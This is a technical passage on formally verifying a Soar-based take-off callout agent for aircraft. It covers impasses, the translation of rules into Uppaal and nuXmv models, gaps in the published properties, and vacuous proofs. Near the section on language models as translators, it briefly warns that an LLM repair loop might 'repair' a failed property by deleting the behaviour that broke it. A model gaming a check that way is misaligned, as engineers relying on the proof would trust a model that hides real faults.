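Soar has three other kinds of impasse besides the tie. One is a conflict, which arises when rules contradict each other, for instance if a rule from the normal procedure prefers "V1" to "abandon" and a rule from the engine-failure procedure prefers the reverse. This could easily happen if different engineers wrote the two procedures, because Soar does not make sure that preferences from separate rules agree.

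If each procedure marked its own callout as required, the result would be a constraint failure. According to the Soar manual, adding more preferences cannot resolve the failure, so one of the conflicting preferences has to be removed.

A no-change impasse occurs when no rule proposes an operator, or when Soar has selected an operator but cannot finish applying it. The second case arises either because no apply rule matches or because the action takes time in the outside world. Raising the landing gear, for example, takes many cycles, and Laird notes that the agent usually just waits during such actions.

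Soar responds to an impasse by creating a substate, a second workspace that contains a description of the problem. Rules written for the substate can look for an answer, for example by predicting the result of each candidate. Soar can also turn the answer into a new rule, a form of learning called chunking. If new input resolves the impasse first, Soar discards the substate. Substates are useful for an agent that has time to deliberate, but a take-off agent has about half a second.

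In a normal take-off, the agent has nothing to do for the 12 seconds between 80 knots and V1, because no callout is due. Soar treats the lack of a proposal as an impasse and creates a substate. If the agent has no rules for substates, nothing happens there either, so Soar creates a substate of the substate. The Soar command reference states that, by default, the program halts when the stack is 23 levels deep. With one cycle per reading, the four-rule agent would reach that depth in under five seconds, long before V1.

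### The 2018 agent and its waiting counter

The 2018 take-off agent has 15 Soar rules. A small connecting program reads the aircraft's speed, altitude, attitude and position from the X-Plane simulator and writes them into working memory. The designers adjusted the simulation so that the speed changed every 150 milliseconds at maximum acceleration, which kept the jumps between readings small.

The rules make a callout by adding a phrase to an entry called "speech", and a separate Python program passes the phrase to the synthesiser. The designers tested the agent by flying a range of scenarios and introducing engine faults at various times.

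None of the 15 rules works in substates, so the designers had to keep the agent from reaching an impasse while it waited for something to happen. They used a technique that programmers call busy waiting. When the agent has nothing else to do, it increases a counter in working memory, and the changed number counts as a new state in Soar.

In the four-rule example, the counter could be a fifth operator that is always a candidate and is marked "worst". While no callout is due, it is the only candidate, so Soar selects it. As soon as a rule proposes a callout, step 7 removes the counter from the candidates and Soar selects the callout. In the 2018 version, nothing limits the counter's value, a fault that the model checker later exposed.

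The agent could also wait by switching a flag between two values, which changes the state in every cycle and cannot overflow. Another option is Soar's `wait-snc` setting, off by default, which makes the program repeat the cycle instead of creating a substate when no rule proposes anything. This is simpler, but it can hide missing rules. If the engineer has forgotten the rule for an engine failure, the agent waits just as it does in a healthy take-off. The setting is also not part of the rules, so a translator that reads only the rules would miss it, and the checked model would then behave differently from the agent.

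The air-taxi agent by Bhattacharyya and colleagues has seven groups of rules, including one called "Idling". It also divides the work differently, with Soar rules handling what a human co-pilot would do, such as warning the pilot, and a separate Java program comparing the sensors and calculating routes to other landing sites. A proof about the rules therefore does not cover those calculations.

### The case for Soar

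The designers considered several rule-based systems, including the General Problem Solver, a problem-solving program from the 1950s, and MYCIN, a medical advice system from the 1970s. The serious alternative to Soar was ACT-R, a cognitive architecture that psychologists use to model human thought. Both Bhattacharyya and colleagues and Neogi and colleagues repeat the reasons given in 2018 for choosing Soar: it has several kinds of memory and learning, its rules are in first-order logic and so suit verification, and engineers can program it, run it on embedded computers and test it quickly in simulation.

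The 2018 agent used 15 fixed rules, without learning or substates, so Soar's memory and learning did not matter for it. ACT-R also has a long-term memory for facts and can learn. For fixed procedures, NASA already had PLEXIL, a language it had designed for executing plans. PLEXIL had a formal semantics, a mathematical definition of what its programs do, and researchers had used a proof tool to show that its plans run deterministically. The designers claimed that Soar's advantage over PLEXIL was learning, so choosing Soar makes more sense for the later agents than for the first one.

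The argument from logic is stronger, though it has limits. The conditions of a Soar rule are mostly simple comparisons joined by "and", and a program can translate them one by one. When Ganeriwala and colleagues translated their toy models by hand, Soar's operators fitted a state machine well. ACT-R was harder to translate because it works on several memory buffers in parallel and uses numerical scores to choose between rules. However, the comparison slightly favours Soar because the researchers left out its chunking, although they also left out ACT-R's random memory retrieval.

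In a Soar rule, a minus sign in front of a condition means that working memory contains no matching entry. This differs from logical negation, because the statement may still be true. Suppose an engineer adds the condition "no engine has failed" to the V1 rule in this way. If the engine sensor's data disappear, the condition holds, and the agent treats the missing data as evidence that no engine has failed.

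Much of a Soar agent's behaviour is also not written in its rules. Ganeriwala, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating LLM Translation for Prompt-Enhanced ACT-R and Soar Models*, used ChatGPT, with human corrections, to translate a simple counting program between Soar and ACT-R. When translating from Soar to ACT-R, they had to write out how impasses are handled, how subgoals are created and when the program stops, all of which Soar had handled implicitly. An engineer who prepares a Soar agent for a model checker also has to write out this implicit behaviour.

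The main difficulty is that Soar has no formal semantics of its own, as the designers acknowledged in 2018. Soar's manual explains the decision cycle in prose, diagrams and simplified pseudocode, so anyone building a translator has to interpret it. ACT-R did not come with a formal semantics either, but researchers have since supplied one, for example in *An Operational Semantics for the Cognitive Architecture ACT-R* (2017).

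The engine failure at 140 knots shows how an interpretation can go wrong. Neogi and colleagues wrote the preference test as an algorithm. Read literally, its last step reports a tie only if some of the remaining operators are marked as indifferent and others are not. Neither "abandon" nor "V1" is marked as indifferent, so the algorithm would pick one of them, whereas the manual's version gives a tie. The paper's prose describes ties correctly, which suggests a slip in the algorithm. But an engineer using a translator built from that algorithm would not see the tie.

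The practical argument for Soar is the strongest. Soar is free, open-source software, and the 2018 team had little trouble connecting it to a flight simulator. Laird (2022), in *An Analysis and Comparison of ACT-R and Soar*, describes ACT-R as mainly for modelling human behaviour and Soar as mainly for building general AI agents. Laird helped create Soar, but the technical differences support this description. ACT-R fires one rule at a time and restricts working memory to a fixed set of buffers, so programmers often have to add buffers for real-world tasks. Soar has no such limit, which makes complex agents easier to build but less likely to reproduce the limits of human short-term memory.

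### Why the agent is not a model of a pilot

The tests of the take-off agent, which is written in Soar, checked whether it followed the procedure, so they do not show that it is a model of a human first officer. Soar takes its inspiration from the human mind, and researchers have used it for detailed models of human behaviour, but such models need evidence from people, such as reaction times and typical errors.

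One of the toy models by Ganeriwala and colleagues shows the difference. It models the fan effect, in which people take longer to recognise a fact about a person or place when they have learned many other facts about that person or place. In ACT-R, the delay follows from how the architecture retrieves memories, and the model's timing closely matches human data. In the Soar version, the modellers imitated the delay by writing rules that add extra cycles whenever several memories match, so the slower responses are not evidence that Soar's memory works like human memory.

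Rules can also come from pilots' own accounts. Neogi and colleagues examined 29 incident reports about arrivals at Charlotte Douglas International Airport and found 99 statements about how pilots and controllers had kept flights safe. They sorted these into 19 strategies, such as preparing an alternative plan and deciding in advance what would trigger it, and then wrote Soar rules from the strategies. Such rules give an agent useful knowledge that a procedures manual may lack. But the reports contain only what people remembered and chose to write down, so they cannot be used to estimate how often a tired first officer would forget to prepare the plan, or call "V1" late.

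## Translating the rules into a model that can be checked

A model checker cannot read a Soar program directly, so the developers of the co-pilot agents wrote two translators. The 2018 translator turns Soar rules into timed automata, which are finite state machines with clocks, for the model checker Uppaal. The 2021 translator produces input for nuXmv, a checker that works in discrete steps. Any resulting proof is about the translated model, so it is useful only if that model behaves as the agent does.

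### Timed automata

A timed automaton is a tuple (L, l₀, C, A, E, I):

- L is a finite set of locations, the named situations the machine can be in, and l₀ is the location where it starts.
- C is a set of clocks. They hold real numbers and all run at the same rate, and the machine can reset them to zero.
- A is a set of actions. Two or more automata can take a step together if one sends a signal (written with `!`) and the others receive it (written with `?`). An automaton can also take an internal step alone.
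- E is a set of edges. Each edge has a starting location, an action, a guard, a set of clocks to reset and a destination. The guard is a condition that has to be true before the machine can take the edge.
- I gives each location an invariant, a condition on the clocks that has to stay true while the machine is there.

A model of the half-second deadline for the V1 callout, for example, needs one clock, x, which counts milliseconds, and three locations: Waiting, Due and Called. Due has the invariant x ≤ 500.

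| From | Action | Guard | Clocks reset | To |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Waiting | `v1_reached?` | none | x | Due |
| Due | `call_v1!` | none | none | Called |

The state of the machine is a pair (l, u), where l is the location and u gives the value of every clock. There are two kinds of step. In a delay step, the machine stays in l while every clock advances by the same amount d, provided the invariant of l holds throughout. In an action step, the machine follows an edge whose guard is true for u, resets the listed clocks and arrives in a location whose invariant is true for the new values. One run of the example is

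(Waiting, 0) → (Waiting, 12000) → (Due, 0) → (Due, 300) → (Called, 300).

Here the aircraft takes 12 seconds to reach V1, and the callout follows 300 milliseconds later. The invariant prevents the machine from waiting 600 milliseconds in Due.

A guard permits a step, but an invariant can force one, so the invariant in the example makes a late callout impossible in the model, however slow the real agent is. To find out whether the agent meets its deadline, the engineer should remove the invariant, model how long the agent's rules take, and check whether the machine can ever be in Due with x above 500.

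Because clocks hold real numbers, even this small machine has infinitely many states. Exhaustive search is still possible because many clock values are equivalent. With time measured in half-seconds, the example's invariant becomes x ≤ 1, and the values of x fall into four classes: exactly 0, between 0 and 1, exactly 1, and above 1. Two values in the same class allow the same future steps, apart from small differences in timing, so the checker need only examine each class once.

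The designers of the take-off agent considered the model checker NuSMV and two general proof tools, PVS and Z3, but chose Uppaal because it can model time and display counterexamples. Uppaal also adds ordinary variables to timed automata, so a guard can test an airspeed as well as a clock.

### The "abandon" rule as a pair of automata

The 2018 translator splits the text of the Soar file into symbols, parses each rule into a tree, collects the variables and then writes an Uppaal file. The parser, generated with a tool called ANTLR, separates the conditions before the arrow from the actions after it.

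Soar stores the airspeed in working memory, at the end of a path that runs from the state through `io`, `input-link` and `flightdata` to `airspeed`. Uppaal has no such structure, so the translator joins the names along the path into one long variable name. It then combines a rule's conditions with "and" to make a guard, and turns the rule's actions into updates, which assign new values to variables.

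Every rule becomes an automaton with two locations, Start and Run. The edge from Start to Run carries the guard and the update. A second edge leads back to Start and has no guard. Translated by hand in this way, the two Soar rules for the "abandon" callout look like this:

```
Propose rule, edge from Start to Run
  signal:  Run_Rule?
  guard:   state_last_call == eighty
           && state_io_input_link_flightdata_engine == failed
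           && state_io_input_link_flightdata_airspeed >= 80
           && state_io_input_link_flightdata_airspeed <= 140
  update:  state_operator_name = call_abandon

Apply rule, edge from Start to Run
  signal:  Run_Rule?
  guard:   state_operator_name == call_abandon
           && state_last_call == eighty
  update:  state_last_call = abandon,
           state_io_output_link_speech = abandon

Both rules, edge from Run to Start
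  signal:  Run_Rule?
```

All the edges in these automata wait for the signal `Run_Rule`, which comes from one more automaton, the scheduler. The scheduler checks whether the agent has reached its goal, and if not, it broadcasts `Run_Rule` to all the rule automata at once. Those in Start fire if their guards are true, and those in Run go back to Start. Then the scheduler checks the goal again.

Suppose the agent has called "80 knots" and an engine fails at 100 knots. The goal is for the last callout to be "rotate" or "abandon".

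| Broadcast | Propose automaton | Apply automaton | Operator name | Last callout |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before the first | In Start | In Start | `call_80` | `eighty` |
| 1 | Start to Run | Stays in Start | `call_abandon` | `eighty` |
| 2 | Run to Start | Start to Run | `call_abandon` | `abandon` |

After the second broadcast, the scheduler finds that the agent has reached the goal, and stops.

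The choice of goal affects which errors the checker can find. If the engineer had chosen "V1 or abandon", the scheduler would also stop after every V1 callout. The model could then never produce a call to abandon after "V1", so the checker would confirm the safety property even for an agent with a faulty engine-failure rule.

The translation makes little use of Uppaal's clocks. Each rule automaton has one, but the published algorithm never resets it and gives the locations no invariants. The model therefore describes the order of the callouts but not their timing, so an engineer who wants to check the half-second deadline has to add that by hand.

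### What the 2018 translator leaves out

The 2018 translator handles conditions joined by "and" or "or", actions that add something to working memory, and two of Soar's twelve kinds of preference. One is presumably the plus sign that proposes an operator, since ordinary propose rules depend on it. The designers still had to add the other ten preferences, arithmetic in actions, and rules for attributes that hold several values at once.

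The four-rule example uses only the plus sign, but the waiting counter described earlier needs both arithmetic and the preference "worst". The designers' Uppaal model of the take-off agent contained a waiting counter, so either a person added it or the translator did slightly more than its description suggests.

Translating a Soar attribute that can hold several values into a Uppaal variable that holds only one can hide a fault. In Soar, the apply rule for "abandon" must delete the old value `eighty` as well as add the new one. If the engineer forgets the deletion line, which is marked with a minus sign, working memory contains both `eighty` and `abandon`. If the captain then decides to continue, the V1 rule will still match when the aircraft passes 140 knots, and the agent will call "V1" after telling the captain to stop. In the Uppaal model, `state_last_call` holds one value at a time,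 so writing `abandon` erases `eighty` automatically and the model does not reproduce the agent's fault.

Missing data cause a similar problem. When a Soar rule tests that an attribute is absent, the translator compares the corresponding variable with a special value, `nil`. This works for variables that hold names, but an airspeed variable always holds a number, so it can't equal `nil`. To represent a sensor that stops sending data, the engineer has to add a variable that records whether the reading is valid, and the Soar rules have to test that variable too.

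### The 2021 translation to nuXmv

Bhattacharyya and colleagues wrote a new translator for the air-taxi agent. They objected that the 2018 framework had no model of the whole architecture and no requirements drawn from research on human-machine interaction, but they did not object to Uppaal itself.

In nuXmv, a model consists of variables and a description of how each variable changes from one step to the next. The translator collects everything that the Soar rules assign to a variable into one case statement. Here are the propose rules for "abandon" and "V1", again translated by hand and with shorter names:

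```
TRANS next(operator_name) = case
  state = run & last_call = eighty & engine = failed
    & airspeed >= 80 & airspeed <= 140   : call_abandon;
  state = run & last_call = eighty
    & airspeed >= 140                    : call_v1;
  TRUE                                   : operator_name;
esac;
```

`next` refers to the variable's value after the step. nuXmv checks the lines in order and uses the first whose condition is true. The last line's condition is always true, so the variable stays unchanged if no earlier condition is true.

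The variable `state` alternates between `start` and `run`, which imitates Soar's cycle of selecting an operator and then applying it. The model moves from `start` to `run` when a rule's conditions are true. Other case statements make the changes that the apply rules make in Soar, such as changing `last_call`.

The translator represents Soar's preferences by position in the list. It puts operators with a priority at the top and the rest at the bottom, so there are only two levels. This is enough to rank every callout above a waiting counter, but not to also rank "abandon" above "V1". Both callouts would be in the top group, where their order would depend on the order in which the translator processed the rules.

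### Choosing between Uppaal and nuXmv

The two tools differ most in how they treat time and numbers.

| | Uppaal | nuXmv, as used in 2021 |
|---|---|---|
| Time | Clocks with real values | Discrete steps |
| Other numbers | Whole numbers within fixed limits | Whole and real numbers without limits |
| Properties | A few fixed forms, such as "always", "eventually" and "leads to" | Linear temporal logic and computation tree logic |

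Linear temporal logic describes what happens along a single run, using words such as "always", "eventually" and "until". Engineers can also use computation tree logic to state that a certain future is possible from some point, whether or not it happens. In either logic they can build long statements out of short ones, which Uppaal's query language mostly does not allow.

Uppaal is the better choice when a requirement has a deadline in seconds. The 2021 team used nuXmv and counted steps instead. For example, one of their properties checks the switch to the laser sensor using a counter with a limit of five. The precision of such a count depends on how steps correspond to seconds. If each step represents one reading every 200 milliseconds, a half-second deadline has to be rounded to two or three steps. Recent versions of nuXmv can also model continuous time, but the 2021 translator does not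 use this feature.

nuXmv is more convenient when rules contain fractions. The air-taxi agent's take-off rule tests whether the throttle is below 0.9, a number that an ordinary Uppaal variable cannot hold. The engineer could use percentages instead and write 90, but would then have to convert every rule and every input in the same way.

Unlimited numbers can give a model infinitely many states, and the checker may then search forever. They can also hide a fault. Uppaal revealed the fault in the take-off agent's waiting counter because the counter exceeded its permitted range. In nuXmv, a counter declared as an unlimited whole number would have kept growing without an error.

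Uppaal is the natural choice for the take-off callouts, which have airspeeds in whole knots and deadlines of half a second, while nuXmv is better suited to the air-taxi agent's throttle settings and position errors.

### One tie, three different results

When an engine fails at exactly 140 knots, the Soar agent reaches a tie between "abandon" and "V1" and stays silent until the next reading. Both translations change this behavior.

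In the nuXmv model above, the line for "abandon" comes first, so the agent calls "abandon". In the Uppaal model, both propose automata receive the broadcast and write to `state_operator_name`. Uppaal carries out these updates one after another, in the order in which the model lists the automata. If the automata are listed in the same order as the rules, "V1" overwrites "abandon" and the agent calls "V1".

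| Version | Callout after an engine failure at 140 knots |
|---|---|
| Soar agent | None until the next reading |
| Uppaal model | "V1" |
| nuXmv model | "abandon" |

The Uppaal result depends on how many automata fire on a broadcast, and the 2018 description is inconsistent about this. In one place a single enabled automaton fires, and in another all the enabled automata do. If only one fires, the checker will explore both callouts. None of these versions includes the silence.

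The engineer can avoid the problem by using the checker to confirm that the conditions of two callout rules are never true together. In the example, the check fails at 140 knots. Changing the upper limit for "abandon" to *below* 140 removes the overlap, so it no longer matters how the translator treats ties.

### Waves, withdrawn proposals and substates

Soar chooses an operator only after the last wave of rules, but the 2018 scheduler has no separate selection step. This matters when one proposal takes longer to appear than another. For example, one rule might have to derive an engine failure from the thrust reading before a second rule can propose "abandon". Soar would wait for both waves and compare "abandon" with "V1". The Uppaal model proposes "V1" at the first broadcast and calls it at the second, when "abandon" is still only a proposal.

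The models also keep proposals that Soar would withdraw. In Soar, new flight data arrive only at the start of a cycle, so the agent proposes and makes a callout on the same reading. The 2018 model updated the airspeed at every step, so with the corrected limit it could propose "abandon" at 139 knots and make the call at 140. The checker would then report a call to abandon at V1 that the agent would never make on those readings. This false counterexample is a fairly harmless nuisance, because the engineer can investigate it and rule it out.

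Leaving out substates is more dangerous. In the four-rule agent, they pile up and halt the program between 80 knots and V1. Neither translated model has substates, and both wait for the airspeed to rise and then call "V1". A checker would therefore prove that the callout always comes, although the real program stops before making it.

### What the correctness proof covers

Carvalho, Bhattacharyya and colleagues (2021), in *Assuring Intelligent Systems*, prove that their translation from Soar rules to timed automata is correct. Their example is an uncrewed aircraft that loses its radio link over a city and must choose among four contingency procedures. They express the rules in monadic second-order logic, which allows statements about sets of objects as well as single objects. They aim to ensure that safety and progress properties checked in Uppaal also hold for the rules.

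The 2018 algorithm had already stated a guarantee of this kind. If a rule's conditions and actions are well-formed logical formulas, the runs of its automaton include every behaviour that firing the rule can produce. Inclusion is enough for many purposes. Let R(agent) be the set of runs that the agent can produce, and R(model) the set of runs that the model can produce. If

R(agent) ⊆ R(model)

and a property holds in every run of the model, then it holds in every run of the agent. The model may contain extra runs, which can cause false alarms but cannot hide a fault. Statements that something *can* happen do not carry over, because the run that makes them true may be one of the extras.

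The 2018 guarantee covers one rule at a time, and inclusion for each rule does not ensure inclusion for the whole agent. In the engine failure at 140 knots, for example, the automata for "abandon" and "V1" each reproduce their own rule exactly, yet the agent has a silent run that the combined model lacks. A proof for the whole agent also has to cover how Soar chooses among operators, handles impasses and times its input.

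Any such proof starts from a mathematical description of the agent, and for Soar someone has to write that description first. The proof can show that the automata match the logical rules, but not that the rules match the running Soar program. Mistakes are easy to make when writing the description. For example, the preference algorithm by Neogi and colleagues contains an error that loses the same tie.

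The proof has an advantage for agents that learn, because it does not depend on how a rule came about. A rule that Soar has learned by chunking can go through the same translation as one that an engineer wrote, provided it stays within the part of the language that the translator supports.

### When every property proves

A correct algorithm can still be implemented incorrectly. Bhattacharyya and colleagues list nine errors from their 2021 study, two of which were in the translation to nuXmv, which is separate from the translation to timed automata.

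One of these errors concerned `superstate`, the attribute that links a Soar substate to the state above it. At the top level its value is `nil`, and rules test for this when the agent starts. The team concluded that the translator should have left it out, though the variable still appears in their published example. Leaving it out is reasonable for an agent that never uses substates, but a translator would have to keep it for an agent that does, because it distinguishes one level of reasoning from another.

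The other error was more serious. Soar does not require programmers to declare whether a variable holds a whole number, a real number or a word, so the translator has to work this out from the rules. It declared some variables as whole numbers although the agent used them as real numbers. One wrong declaration, for the air brake, made every property that should have failed appear to be proved. The team became suspicious because the proofs finished immediately.

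The likely explanation is a contradiction in the model. If a rule sets the air brake to 0.5 but the model defines the air brake as a whole number, no next step can satisfy both. The model then has no complete runs in which this rule fires. If the rule fires in every run, the model has no complete runs at all, and any statement about every run is true because no run exists that could violate it.

Engineers can guard against this by giving the checker a property that must be false, such as "the airspeed never rises above zero". If the checker proves it, something is wrong with the model. They can also check that the model can reach each callout at least once. These tests are quick, but they reveal only models that are empty or badly restricted, so they would not catch the missing tie at 140 knots.

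A better test for that kind of error is to feed the same sequence of readings to the Soar agent and the model and compare their callouts. The readings should include the values at which rules begin or stop matching, such as 79, 80, 139, 140 and 141 knots, each with and without an engine failure. Agreement wouldn't prove the two equivalent, but a disagreement would show which readings to investigate.

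### Modelling the architecture separately

Much of the difficulty comes from translating the rules while leaving the architecture's own behaviour mostly implicit. *On Formal Verification of ACT-R Architectures and Models* (Langenfeld, Westphal and Podelski, 2019) avoids this by using one group of timed automata for ACT-R itself, including its memory and its way of choosing rules, and another for the rules of a particular program. An engineer can reuse the first group with any program that needs the same parts of ACT-R.

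The model chooses a rule in two phases. First, the rule-selection automaton sends a broadcast, and every rule whose conditions are true marks itself as enabled in a shared list. The automaton then picks one rule from the list and signals it to fire. When several rules are enabled, Uppaal examines every possible choice, so no outcome is missed because of the order in which the rules were written.

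The same design would work for Soar. The propose rules would add their operators to a list, and a separate automaton would run the eight-step preference test on the list and report any tie. The translator would be larger, but an engineer could compare the selection automaton with the Soar manual step by step.

Langenfeld and colleagues also measured how the search grows. They used programs that add numbers by counting, on a laptop with 8 gigabytes of memory.

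| Program | States | Time |
|---|---|---|
| 1,000 stored facts, short calculation | 165 | 2.7 seconds |
| 1,000 stored facts, 999 counting steps | 29,931 | 254.8 seconds |
| 1,000 rules, longest calculation | 17,230 | 11.9 seconds |

They also checked a published model of human spatial reasoning with about 40 rules. Uppaal took 146 milliseconds to show that the model could never get stuck, for any combination of two premises and a conclusion. These figures are encouraging for an agent with 15 rules. However, the counting programs follow nearly the same path every time, which keeps the number of states low. A take-off in which an engine can fail at any reading has many more paths, and the number of rules is a poor guide to how many there are.

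This work is also limited because the researchers translated the rules by hand and assumed perfect memory, whereas ACT-R normally lets stored facts become harder to retrieve. Langenfeld, Westphal and Podelski (2020) later argued in *A framework for the formal operational description of ACT-R* that translating individual programs can be automated once the architecture has a well-structured formal model.

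*An Operational Semantics for the Cognitive Architecture ACT-R* instead translates ACT-R into Constraint Handling Rules, a logic-based programming language. Researchers have used this translation to test for confluence, which means that the final result is the same whatever order the rules fire in. A confluence test for Soar rules would help anyone relying on the 2018 scheduler, because if the rules passed, the order of updates would not affect the final result.

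### Checking the agent program directly

Louise Dennis, Michael Fisher and colleagues check agent programs directly, without first turning the rules into a separate model. They write an interpreter for the agent language in Java and run it inside an extended version of Java PathFinder, a model checker for Java programs. The checker executes the agent's code and goes back to try every alternative wherever the program or its environment could behave in more than one way.

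This removes the risk that a translator omits a tie or a substate, because the checker also explores the interpreter that runs the agent. The engineer still has to model the aircraft and the pilot. The search is also much slower, since each step of the agent involves many steps of Java.

The approach might work for the take-off agent, which runs on JSoar, a version of Soar written in Java. But Dennis, Fisher and colleagues designed their interpreters with model checking in mind, and JSoar would probably need considerable simplification. A sensible compromise would be to check most properties on the fast translated model and run the actual program for a few short, critical stretches, such as the second before V1.

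### Language models as translators

Language models could reduce the work of writing translators, particularly for the parts of Soar that the 2018 version does not support, but there is still little evidence from cognitive architectures. In *Comparing LLMs for Prompt-Enhanced ACT-R and Soar Model Development*, Wu, Souza and colleagues used ChatGPT4 and Google Bard to create ACT-R and Soar models for two simulated tasks, one of which was driving. Ganeriwala, Wu and colleagues used ChatGPT, with human corrections, to translate the counting program, which has no deadlines, failed sensors or conflicting procedures. Both tests used language models that are now old, so they are weak evidence of how well a current one would translate a cockpit agent.

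Other researchers connect language models to a checker. *PAT Agent Autoformalization for Model Checking* (2025) describes a system that builds a formal model from a description in ordinary language and repairs the model when verification finds a problem. *Bridging LLM Planning Agents and Formal Methods* (2025) similarly proposes using a language model to translate plans and conventional software to reason about them.

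A repair loop is good at removing errors the checker can report, such as syntax errors or failed properties. It is less reliable when the translation is wrong but every property passes, as happened with the air brake. The language model may even "repair" a failed property by removing the behaviour that broke it. For example, if an engineer asked for a model in which the agent always calls either "V1" or "abandon", a translation that left out substates would pass, but the Soar program would still halt on the runway.

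## Checking normal take-off and engine failure for progress and safety

The designers of the 2018 take-off agent checked it in two Uppaal models, one of a normal take-off and one of the engine-failure procedure. The translator produced automata for the agent's rules, but the airspeed comes from outside those rules, so the designers added a separate automaton that updates the speed at every step. They describe this automaton as a first-order model of velocity, which they planned to refine.

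The simplest model of this kind adds a fixed amount each time:

vₖ₊₁ = vₖ + a·Δt

Here vₖ is the airspeed at step k, a is the acceleration and Δt is the duration of one step. A more realistic version would reduce a as drag grows. Either way, the current speed alone determines the next one, so the model can't represent a gust or a failed sensor. The designers called their case deterministic and left uncertainty for later work.

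This limits what their proofs can show. If the airspeed can follow only one course and the rules fire in a fixed order, the model has exactly one run. A proof that a callout comes "in every run" then covers a single take-off, much as one simulator flight does. The checker's only remaining advantage is following the run to its end.

Bhattacharyya and colleagues also built the inputs for their air-taxi agent by hand, as an input template in nuXmv.

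### The four published properties

The designers list four properties, R1 to R4. In Uppaal's notation, they are:

```
R1  state_io_input_link_flightdata_airspeed == 80
      --> state_operator_name == callaa
R2  A<> state_operator_name == callaa
R3  A<> state_operator_name == callrotate
R4  state_abandon == true --> applycallAbandon_0.Run
```

`A<> p` means that p eventually becomes true in every run. `A[] p` means that p is true in every state of every run. The arrow, which Uppaal users read as "leads to", combines the two:

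p --> q is the same as A[] (p imply A<> q).

So whenever p is true, q must be true at that moment or later. The name `callaa` stands for the "Airspeed alive" callout.

| Property | The designers' meaning | Model |
|---|---|---|
| R1 | An airspeed greater than 80 knots leads to the "Airspeed alive" callout | Normal take-off |
| R2 | Every run eventually reaches the "Airspeed alive" callout | Normal take-off |
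| R3 | Every run eventually reaches the "Rotate" callout | Normal take-off |
| R4 | The agent abandons the take-off if an engine is out and the speed is below the threshold | Engine failure |

R1 connects "Airspeed alive" with 80 knots, although in the usual crew script "Airspeed alive" comes at the first airspeed reading and "80 knots" is a separate callout. More surprisingly, none of the four properties includes the "V1" callout. The designers introduce the list with "such as", so they may have checked others.

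### The counter that ran out of range

While checking R1, R2 and R3 on the normal take-off model, the designers got an out-of-range error from the agent's unlimited waiting counter.

By default, integers in Uppaal range from −32,768 to 32,767. The counter increases by one every 100 milliseconds, so it would take about 55 minutes to reach the upper limit. An aircraft that gains 4.5 knots a second takes about 13 seconds to go from 80 knots to a V1 of 140, and the counter rises by about 130 in that time. In the simulator flights, something always happened long before the counter could overflow.

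The designers concluded that the agent could "time out, in some respects" during long periods without events. The seriousness of this problem depends on the size of the counter in the program that runs the agent. At the same rate, a 32-bit counter would last almost seven years and a 64-bit counter would outlast any aircraft. The Uppaal error therefore shows that the design is careless, but not that the agent would fail while waiting on a runway.

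The counter does more harm to the check itself, because each increment creates a new state and a waiting model never returns to an earlier one. The checker has to find a loop to show that a callout never comes, and the counter prevents one from forming. With a two-valued flag instead, an endless wait would be a loop of two states, which the checker could find and report.

Some loops are real faults. In a toy model by Ganeriwala and colleagues, an agent must measure out a volume, such as 2 litres, using 3-litre and 5-litre jugs. The ACT-R version may loop because it does not evaluate the long-term results of its moves. A step counter in that model would make each pass through the loop look new and hide the fault.

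In *Preliminary Application of Formal Verification to an Autonomy Architecture for Unmanned Aircraft*, Humphrey and Muñoz describe three possible results of a check: the model satisfies the property, the checker finds a counterexample, or the search is incomplete and doesn't settle the question. When an out-of-range error stops the search, the result is incomplete, so R1 is neither proved nor disproved until the engineer repairs the counter and runs the check again.

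The designers do not describe such a repair or a second run. They say they proved the properties on both models, but they report a specific pass only for R4, on the engine-failure model. R4 is therefore the clearest positive result. For R1, R2 and R3, they give only the general statement and report an error without explaining how it was resolved.

### When R1 tests nothing

The designers' wording of R1 refers to speeds *greater than* 80 knots, but the formula tests for *exactly* 80. Suppose the aircraft gains 4.5 knots a second from a standstill, and the model records the speed every 200 milliseconds in tenths of a knot. Each reading is 0.9 knots higher than the last, so the recorded speed goes from 79.2 to 80.1 and never equals 80. The condition before the arrow is then never true, so R1 passes vacuously, even if the agent has no callout rules.

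The designers do not say how much the airspeed in their model rises at each step, so it is unclear whether this happened in 2018. If it rose one knot at a time, it reached 80 knots and R1 was a real test. If it rose three knots at a time from a standstill, it went from 78 to 81 and R1 tested nothing.

The obvious repair is to replace `== 80` with `>= 80`, but a good agent would then fail. At 150 knots the airspeed is still above 80, so the property would require another "Airspeed alive" callout at that point or later. The agent made that callout long ago and will not repeat it. The condition has to apply only until the agent has spoken. For the illustrative four-rule agent, with shortened variable names, the property becomes:

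```
(airspeed >= 80 && last_call == none) --> last_call == eighty
```

This version also tests the callout itself. R1, R2 and R3 test `state_operator_name`, which the propose rule sets, but the apply rule makes the callout. If the apply rule for "Rotate" contained a misspelt condition, the agent would propose the callout but never make it, and R3 would still pass.

### What R2, R3 and R4 leave open

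R2 and R3 require a callout to come eventually, so a callout that comes far too early still satisfies them. For example, an agent that called "Rotate" at 20 knots would satisfy R3. The engineer needs a separate safety property to forbid this, such as `A[] (last_call == rotate imply call_speed >= 145)`, where the variable `call_speed` stores the airspeed at the latest callout.

R3 also applies only to a take-off without failures. After a call to abandon, the agent should not call "Rotate", so R3 ought to fail on the engine-failure model. A progress property that suits both models is:

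```
A<> (last_call == rotate || last_call == abandon)
```

Progress properties like R2 and R3 can pass only if something in the model, such as the scheduler, forces it to keep moving. Otherwise, a timed automaton may wait forever in a location that has no invariant, and Uppaal counts this as a run. An engineer who adds clocks to the model has to keep that mechanism, or every progress property will fail for a reason unrelated to the agent.

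R4 has a different gap. Its formula applies only when the flag `state_abandon` is true, so it shows that the agent then acts, but not that the flag becomes true when an engine fails below the threshold. If a faulty rule never set the flag, R4 would pass trivially. If a faulty rule set it at 160 knots, R4 would pass only if the agent then made the dangerous callout.

For the four-rule agent, a version that starts from the engine instead of the flag is:

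```
(engine == failed && last_call == eighty
  && airspeed >= 80 && airspeed < 140) --> last_call == abandon
```

### The missing property: no call to abandon after "V1"

None of the published properties forbids the agent from calling for a stop after it has called "V1". Such a property would have to refer to the past, because `A[]` examines one state at a time and `last_call` holds only the latest callout. In *Verification of Decision Procedures Modeled in Intelligent Agents*, the same research group listed the "need for a pre-operator" among its difficulties with Uppaal, by which it presumably meant an operator that returns a variable's previous value.

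An extra variable solves the problem. Let `said_v1` be false at the start, and let the apply rule for "V1" make it true. No rule ever changes it back. The property is then:

```
A[] !(said_v1 && last_call == abandon)
```

The exclamation mark means "not". In the four-rule agent, `last_call` can change in only four ways:

| Callout | Required value of `last_call` | New value |
|---|---|---|
| "80 knots" | `none` | `eighty` |
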